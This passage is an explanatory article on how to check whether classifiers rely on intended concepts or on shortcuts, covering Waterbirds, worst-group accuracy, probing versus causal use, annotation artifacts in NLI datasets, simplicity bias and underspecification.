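# Checking whether classifiers rely on the concepts humans assume they use

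## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a concept?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, or gives each label a probability. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that flag tumours in scans or name the animal in a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Engineers collect examples, called training data, attach the right label to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They hold back other labelled examples as test data, and the classifier's test accuracy is the share of these it gets right.

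High test accuracy shows that the network has some rule that gives right answers on examples like those in the test set, but it doesn't show which rule. The intended concept is the property of the input that the classifier's builders mean the label to depend on. For a bird classifier, this is the kind of bird. But if one kind of bird mostly appears in front of water, water correlates with the label too. A proxy is a cue that correlates with the label in some data but isn't the intended concept. A decision rule built on a proxy is a shortcut if it works on the usual test data and fails when the correlation breaks.

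Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he could not. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use the horse as an analogy for classifiers that depend on backgrounds, textures or secondary objects. They call the problem "spurious correlation". Much of the same work goes by the names "shortcut learning", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias".

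### Two rules with the same score

The standard worked example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made for the purpose. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds such as gulls and albatrosses got the label "waterbird", as did waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other species got the label "landbird". In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird stands in front of the matching background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the full counts:

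| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 photographs, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 184 landbirds over water and all 56 waterbirds over land.

An ordinary test set comes from the same pool as the training data and has roughly the same proportions, so the background rule would score about 95% there too. A classifier that recognises the birds themselves, whatever the background, but gets one in twenty wrong would also score 95%, so we can't tell the two apart by test accuracy.

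Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the background rule from the bird recogniser. To compute it, researchers split the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and proxy value, measure the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. The background rule gets 0%, while the bird recogniser gets 95% if its errors are spread evenly across the groups.

Real networks differ in this way. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, in two ways, each for a single pass through the Waterbirds training data. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, gave 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Minimising the error on whichever group is doing worst gave 93.2% and 86.0%. Choosing by average accuracy would favour the first network, even though it misclassifies nearly every bird in its worst group.

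Longer training helped only partly. After 300 passes, the ordinary network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. By then it labelled every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness showed up only on new photographs.

In the test set behind these figures, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that they would have enough of the rare combinations to measure. They then calculated the averages by weighting each group's result by its share of the training data. Without the weighting, the background rule would score 50% on this set.

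Worst-group accuracy has limits. Somebody must already suspect the background and must have marked it in every test image. A low figure also does not explain itself. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a test of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, without any training on Waterbirds. It scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. The skew in those 4,795 photographs cannot have caused that gap. CLIP may have picked up a similar association from its own training data, or the worst group may contain birds that are hard to tell apart in any setting, and group accuracies alone do not settle which. (Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues note, and these blur every score a little.)

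Researchers often report the AUROC for classifiers that give a score instead of only a label. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. AUROC is no better than accuracy at exposing a shortcut. A classifier that gives a score of 1 to water backgrounds and 0 to land backgrounds has an AUROC of 0.95 on the Waterbirds training data. On the two minority groups alone, its AUROC is 0, because every landbird there outscores every waterbird.

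### Reliance

A classifier relies on a cue to the extent that its output would change if the cue changed and everything else stayed fixed. For example, a classifier relies on the background of a bird photograph if its output would change when the same bird stood in front of something else. Comparing group accuracies is a less direct test, because the groups contain different photographs.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give a formula for the average of this change. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for input *x*, for instance the probability that it gives to "waterbird". Let *C* be a cue with the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The effect of the cue is then

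$$\text{Effect}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C=0)]$$

E is the average over inputs, and *do*(*C* = 1), standard notation from the study of causality, means that someone sets the cue to 1, whatever value it would otherwise have had. If *C* is a water background, the rule that uses only the background has an effect of 1 because its output goes from 0 to 1 for every input, while a rule that uses only the bird has an effect of 0.

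Setting a cue to a chosen value is an intervention, whereas selecting examples in which it already has that value is an observation, and the two can give very different answers. For example, a perfect bird recogniser would answer "waterbird" on 1,057 of the 1,241 Waterbirds training photographs with water backgrounds (85.2%) and on 56 of the 3,554 with land backgrounds (1.6%). Pasting every bird onto the opposite background would change none of these answers, so the classifier does not rely on the background. Yet someone who only compared the two groups of photographs would find a difference of almost 84 percentage points and might well conclude that it does. The difference arises because the groups contain different birds, and an intervention removes it by keeping each bird and changing only the background.

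Goyal and colleagues found the same thing in a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so a rule based on colour would have been right 90% of the time. But with enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they flipped a bar's colour, so the measured effect of colour was zero. A strong proxy in the training data is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the network uses one.

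The formula can understate how much a classifier relies on a concept, because positive and negative changes cancel in the average. Suppose a water background raises the output from 0.3 to 0.7 for ducks and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 for gulls, and the two are equally common. The average effect is zero, although the background changes the output for every bird. Measuring the size of each change, regardless of its direction, would reveal the dependence.

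The definition can also be hard to apply in practice, because it assumes that someone can change one concept and leave the others alone. Goyal and colleagues point out that this fails when, for example, two concepts exclude each other. Changing one concept alone is easy in Waterbirds because the photographs are composites, but it is harder in most datasets.

### In the data, inside the network, in the decision

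A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one from it. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its representation of that input, and the numbers in it are activations. Since researchers can record these vectors, they can ask whether a cue has left a trace in them, and that adds another claim to the two already in play. Three claims about a cue are easy to run together:

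- **Correlation:** the cue goes with the label in the data.
- **Readability:** the value of the cue can be worked out from one of the network's representations.
- **Use:** the output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed.

Researchers can check for correlation using only the dataset, before any classifier exists. To check for readability, they usually train a probe, a small second classifier that takes the first classifier's representation as its input. A classifier uses a concept if its reliance on that concept is greater than zero, and researchers test for this with an intervention.

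An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A grocer wants a classifier that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by their skin. She has 100 photographs of each. The tray under the fruit is blue in 90 of the photographs of ripe tomatoes and white in 90 of the photographs of unripe ones. Tray colour therefore correlates with the label, regardless of which network she trains.

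Suppose her network crops every photograph to the middle of the fruit and computes two numbers, the redness and the glossiness of the skin. Tray colour still correlates with ripeness in the data, but it never enters the network. A probe could still predict the tray from the redness and be right about nine times in ten, because red tomatoes mostly lie on blue trays. It is fairer to test the probe on ripe tomatoes only, where it could do no better than predict "blue" every time.

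Without the crop, the network might compute both redness and tray colour, but output "ripe" whenever redness passes a threshold. A probe could then recover the tray colour from the representation, even though swapping the trays would not change any output. Su and Zhang (2026) use this kind of construction in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* to prove that a classifier doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its representation. Their representation consists of two independent quantities, *M* and *Z*, and their classifier outputs the sign of *Z*. A probe recovers *M* exactly, but intervening on *M* never changes the output.

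If the network instead adds redness and tray colour together before applying the threshold, it uses the tray. Moving a borderline tomato from a white tray to a blue one flips the answer. This would still happen in new photographs for which the grocer had chosen each tray by tossing a coin, so that tray colour and ripeness were uncorrelated. Whether a classifier uses a feature depends on the classifier, not on the correlations in a particular dataset.

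*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same separation in trained vision transformers, image networks that keep a separate vector for each patch of the picture, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' vectors with high accuracy, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. Probe accuracy alone therefore can't establish or rule out that a network uses a concept.

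Information can be present in a form that is hard to extract. For example, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them much further before a simple readout could identify the object. They also observe that researchers use "representation" for internal states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that affect behaviour. A statement that a network "represents" gender could therefore mean any of these.

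Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. They recommend testing artificial networks by selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

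### Which rule is the intended one?

Measuring how much a classifier relies on a cue doesn't show whether it should. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data on which they succeed. Its example is a network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

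The widest class contains every possible rule, including those that fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. A narrower class contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new pictures from the same source, as a memorised list of the training pictures would. A still narrower class contains the rules that also pass an ordinary test. For the stars and moons, it includes at least three rules: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Shortcuts are the rules in this class that fail on systematically different data. The intended solution is the rule that still works on such data, which here is to go by shape.

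Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on these pictures, and it learned to classify them by the shapes' location. When they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. Several rules fit the training data, and the network's design helped determine which one it learned.

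Nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right choice. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and they say a good test on different data should have a well-defined intended solution. The test's designer therefore has to decide beforehand which solution is intended. If someone had wanted a location detector, a network that used shape would have been taking the shortcut, and a test with the shapes moved around would have exposed it.

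Appealing to generalisation does not avoid the choice either. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, although that is the usual meaning in statistics. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it did harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang respond to the most common reason by arguing that no rule holds on all possible data and that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. Expecting a classifier to use only the cues a human would use is also a problem, because the makers of a medical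 classifier may want it to do better than doctors, perhaps by using signs that doctors miss.

Waterbirds also rests on such a choice. Bell and Wang observe that its design assumes the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird. This is true of the dataset by construction, because the label depends on a list of species, but it is less clear outdoors. A birdwatching app could sensibly use the lake behind a distant bird as evidence of what the bird is. The same app would work poorly in a search for seabirds that a storm had blown inland, because every bird of interest would be a waterbird on land.

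## How do proxies get into training data, and why do classifiers learn them?

Waterbirds was designed to contain a proxy, but in most datasets the proxy is accidental and can go unnoticed for years. A well-documented case comes from natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first.

The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The intended concept is a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should be of little help in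 predicting the label. An easy way to look for proxies is therefore to hide the premise and measure how accurate a classifier still is.

### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. About 2,500 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. This gave 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which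 has 433,000 pairs collected by nearly the same procedure. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction.

Suppose a worker gets the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and wants to finish quickly.

1. **Definitely true.** The safe way to write a true sentence is to claim less than the caption does, by dropping details or replacing a specific word with a general one. The SNLI entry for this caption has "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Over thousands of captions, the same habit turns dogs into animals, guitars into instruments and beaches into the outdoors.
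2. **Definitely false.** The quickest way is to deny something, and here the worker wrote that the woman is *not* taking money for her sticks. Another way is to put the person to sleep, which rules out almost any activity that a caption might describe.
3. **Might be true.** The worker needs a plausible detail that the caption doesn't settle. In this case it was a motive: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". Such additions bring in words like "because", and they make the sentence longer.

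This reconstruction comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who called the patterns left by the writing task "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They also suspect that the instructions contributed, because SNLI's workers saw the example about the two dogs, and its sample answers already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Nobody watched the workers write, so their habits are inferred from the words they chose. But the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data and not in text written under more natural conditions, which also suggests that the writing task is the source.

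Each example in a dataset can be sound and correctly labelled even when patterns across the whole dataset predict the labels. When other workers relabelled about a tenth of SNLI, the majority agreed with the original writer on 91.2% of those pairs.

### Guessing the label from half the input

To measure how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, without the premises. It represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and ignores word order beyond those pairs. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline). On MultiNLI it was 53.9% for test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% for pairs from other kinds, against majority baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

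To find the words responsible, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share of hypotheses that contain word *w* and have label *c*. The fraction equals *p*(*c* | *w*) / *p*(*c*), the label's frequency among hypotheses with the word divided by its frequency overall. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but 90% of those with "nobody" are, the fraction is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1 (using natural logarithms). A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0. Rare words can get extreme values by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI.

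The highest-scoring words fitted the three habits. They included "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" for entailment, and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" for contradiction. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Neutral hypotheses had words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite". They also tended to be longer, and half of the SNLI hypotheses with a combined total of 12 or more words and punctuation marks were neutral. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, possibly because workers had written them by deleting part of the caption.

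To test whether networks that see both sentences also use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. They tested three of the best networks of the time, all trained on full pairs. The MultiNLI figures here are for test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data.

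| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the networks depend heavily on artifacts. The drop of more than 20 points is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because the hard pairs may be harder in other ways. It would help to know how people do on the same subset. The table also contains evidence against the conclusion. FastText gets 0% on the hard pairs by construction, and so would a network that had learned only fastText's rule. DIIN got 72.7% on SNLI's hard pairs, so it must have been using something more.

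SNLI and MultiNLI are extreme cases of a wider problem. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. They grouped the datasets by how the hypotheses were produced. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses on request. In "judged" datasets, people only labelled pairs that came from elsewhere. In "recast" datasets, a program converted the hypotheses from data for another task.

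| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

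The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gains relative to the baseline were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but automatically constructed datasets could contain proxies too. FN+ was built by swapping single words in existing sentences, and bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled "entailed" and 50 that it had correctly labelled "not entailed", and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the second.

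SPR's hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise. Using only the hypothesis, the network beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%, which came from systems that saw both sentences. Here the hypothesis reveals the label because of a fact about the world, and Poliak and colleagues hesitate to class this with quirks of the data.

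Researchers still use this check, now usually called a partial-input baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) runs it with ELECTRA, a much stronger language model than those of 2018.

### Is every telltale word an artifact?

The SPR case raises the question of which correlations should count as faults. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the radical position that, in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is a fault. It argues that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after "not", and a competent reader takes that into account. So in a dataset meant to test competence, no single word should provide any information about the label. The paper calls a task with this property a competency problem. With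 two labels, this means that *p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.5 for every word *x*.

They also give a simple model of how real data depart from this. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person collecting examples discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain it, perhaps because they sound odd. For every positive review with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so

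$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the collector discards half of them, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Hiring more workers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all read the same instructions.

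To test a word, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic, which measures how far the observed share of a label is from the expected share, in units of the variation that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with the label in question, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 in SNLI. Poliak and colleagues counted "sleeping" 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, which is about 95 where chance would give 36. The denominator is √(0.222/108) = 0.045, so *z* = (0.88 − 0.33)/0.045, or about 12. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level, corrected for testing 28,000 different words, which puts the cut-off at a *z* of about 5, far below the value for "sleeping".

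The test also finds words that PMI would rank near the bottom. If a word occurs 10,000 times and 36% of those occurrences have the same label, its PMI with that label is only 0.08, but its *z* is 5.7. In SNLI, the two words with the highest *z* for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which people would be unlikely to notice by reading the examples.

Such weak correlations seem to affect classifiers too. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a language network trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 lowest. On average, ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the network treats the same words in a sentence.

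Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups together very different features. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. The label is therefore invariant to "pizza" and sensitive to "amazing", although both words are informative about it. Another group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as criticism.

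He shows with a toy grammar how demanding the condition is. Every sentence has a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If reviewers negate the verb 10% of the time, whatever their opinion, then "delicious" and other words of praise occur in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. To make both the verb and the adjective uninformative, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious". Reviewers don't write like that, and a larger grammar would need more such coincidences. Even in the balanced case, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the label, so a word can be uninformative on its own and still affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that the label depends on, and argues that the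 second kind is more common in language tasks.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but they want it balanced in a test of understanding, because otherwise a classifier can pass by spotting the word. Eisenstein accepts that a correlation is a warning sign, but thinks only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are dangerous. His position seems more practical for finding shortcuts, since a *z* of 12 can direct us to a word but can't establish that it is a proxy. However, it has an awkward consequence for negation, the artifact that first drew attention to SNLI. Adding "not" does change what a sentence means, and Eisenstein admits that neither his criterion nor theirs gives a reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious".

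### Why training favours the easy cue

A classifier can learn a proxy that is present in its training data, but it won't necessarily do so. Ordinary training lowers the average error, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, that calculation doesn't distinguish the intended cue from a proxy. This alone doesn't explain why networks so often learn the proxy when a better cue is available.

Part of the answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial data in which they controlled every cue. Each example had 50 numbers and one of two labels. The first number was a simple but imperfect cue. A single threshold at zero gave the right label for 95% of the examples, because in one example out of ten the number lay in a narrow band around zero, where it carried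 no information about the label. The other 49 numbers were complex but perfect cues. The values of each fell into seven separate stretches that alternated between the labels, so a rule needed six thresholds, but it was then right every time. (The experimenters also rotated the data, so that each input to the network was a mixture of the cues.)

Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, searching over four training settings to get the best performance from each network. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, about what the simple cue allows by itself. To see which cues the networks were using, they replaced a cue's value in each test example with its value in another example chosen at random. Doing this to the simple cue reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, while doing it to all 49 complex cues made no difference. When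 they removed the simple cue from the data and trained the same kinds of network again, accuracy was 100%. So the networks could learn a perfect rule, but didn't learn it when an easier one was right 95% of the time.

The same group found this in pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and changing the photograph had no effect. Yet one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

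These experiments measure reliance directly, but they can't show how often real data are like this. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real proxies tend to be the simple cues. Networks don't always prefer the simple cue, though. The network trained on red and green bars in the previous section ended up not using colour, which is about as simple as a cue can be, but the intended cue there was easy too.

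The word "simple" also covers several properties that can make a cue easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input, which adds no information. Because the two cues were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so they measured only the reliance beyond that.

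When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with more layers and was much weaker in purely linear networks. It also appeared in an image network that had to classify pictures by the colours of a circle and a square. Making the circle larger made the network rely more on it than on the square.

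Predictivity and availability may be hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose when the shortcut's correlation with the label rose. If a dataset has several shortcuts, however, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others.

### When the data do not decide

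Two networks with the same design and the same training data often learn different shortcuts, so training does not always pick the easiest cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied BERT in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. BERT is a language network that engineers first train on a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of a task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting values. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI, again with different seeds.

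The 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on tests built to expose particular shortcuts. One of these tests, HANS, contains sentence pairs in which shared words no longer signal entailment. A classifier's rank on the ordinary test was almost uncorrelated with its rank on HANS (0.07), so choosing the most accurate of the 100 would not have helped avoid the shortcut.

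The same 20 fine-tunings of five copies gave a similar result on another task, scoring how alike two sentences are. For many professions, D'Amour and colleagues compared how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" scored to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two scores with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across classifiers, although their scores on the task itself ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

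Underspecification means that the data and the design allow many rules with equally good test results, and training arrives at one of them by chance. A different problem arises when the proxy adds information that the intended concept lacks. The rule with the best score then has to use the proxy, so avoiding it lowers accuracy. Under underspecification, a better rule may be available with no loss of accuracy, but test accuracy isn't enough to identify it.

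The pretraining seed also mattered, so some of the variation existed before the networks saw any labelled examples. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report mixed evidence on whether more pretraining or a larger network reduces the problem. They took pairs that a classifier had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaced the premise with one from an unrelated pair. The right label is then almost always "neutral", so a classifier that uses the premise should change its answer. The classifier's attentiveness is the share of its answers that change.

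They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of six language networks on MultiNLI. In five of the six, the larger version was less attentive. For example, attentiveness fell from 74.6% to 64.3% in BERT and from 81.3% to 71.5% in T5. The results for the sixth, T5-1.1, are inconsistent. In the results table, attentiveness rises from 46.9% to 79.4% with size, but in the text, the lower figure belongs to the larger version. Without fine-tuning, larger versions were sometimes more attentive. Flan-T5, which had extra training on following instructions, rose from 66.5% in its smallest version to 98.9% in its largest. GPT-3 scored 92.9% without worked examples in its prompt and 62.0% with them, although the examples made it more accurate. All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

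Changing the training data had a clearer effect than changing the model's size. Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises, labelled "neutral", to the training data of the larger T5. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its test accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the added pairs were of the same kind as those used to measure attentiveness, so the gain may be narrower than it looks.

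### Able to ignore the premise, but does it?

A partial-input baseline is a separate classifier trained on the hypotheses without the premises. It shows that the hypotheses contain enough information to do well, but not whether a classifier trained on both sentences relies on that information alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) investigated this question for SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

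They trained two copies of RoBERTa, a language network similar to BERT. The copy that saw only hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, and the copy that saw both sentences reached 91%. They then collected pairs that were likely to contain artifacts, because either the hypothesis-only copy or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled them correctly. They rewrote the premise by hand in 300 of these pairs so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For example, one hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one put her on an ox in the Sahara. Any artifact in the hypothesis still points to the old label, so a classifier that relies on the hypothesis will get the new pair wrong.

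The copy trained on both sentences was right on 73% of the rewritten pairs on average, compared with 16% for a bag-of-words classifier that also saw both sentences. So RoBERTa was using the premise, even though its training data was full of artifacts. Its accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment and between 76% and 78% for four of the other five changes, but only 42% for neutral to entailment, not far above guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, which overlooks this case. They do acknowledge that the model sometimes relied on artifacts, and they call a strong partial-input baseline a warning sign that isn't conclusive by itself.

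Whether a classifier neglects part of its input also depends on the dataset. In SQuAD 2.0, a classifier must answer a question from a passage or report that the passage has no answer. Elazar and colleagues found that a network trained on only part of this input could score 98.5%, yet networks trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when the question and passage no longer belonged together. Networks trained on MultiNLI, where the hypothesis alone reveals much less about the label, changed their answers far less often when the two parts were mismatched. How much one part of the input reveals is therefore a poor predictor of whether a classifier will neglect the other.

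A classifier can also use both sentences without judging whether one follows from the other. If it only counted the words they share, it would still depend on the premise every time. As Elazar and colleagues point out, such a classifier could get an almost perfect score on their test, because a random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, and still fail on HANS.

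## What can be learned by editing the input?

A careful edit to the premise can expose a classifier that only counts the words it shares with the hypothesis, which a random premise won't do. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Changing the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge" keeps the same shared words but removes the entailment. This edit will change the answer of a classifier that works out who paid whom, but it cannot change the answer of one that only compares words.

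This edit keeps the cue and changes the correct label, which tests whether the classifier relies on the intended concept. An experimenter can also test for reliance on the proxy by removing the cue and keeping the label. For example, the hypothesis "Someone gave a court official money" still follows from the original premise but shares no words with it. If the classifier stops answering "entailment", it may have been relying on the shared words, or it may not know that a judge is a court official. The hard part of both edits is changing nothing else.

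### Sentences on which the shortcut fails

McCoy and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained on MultiNLI use three heuristics, each of which treats some kind of word overlap as a sign of entailment.

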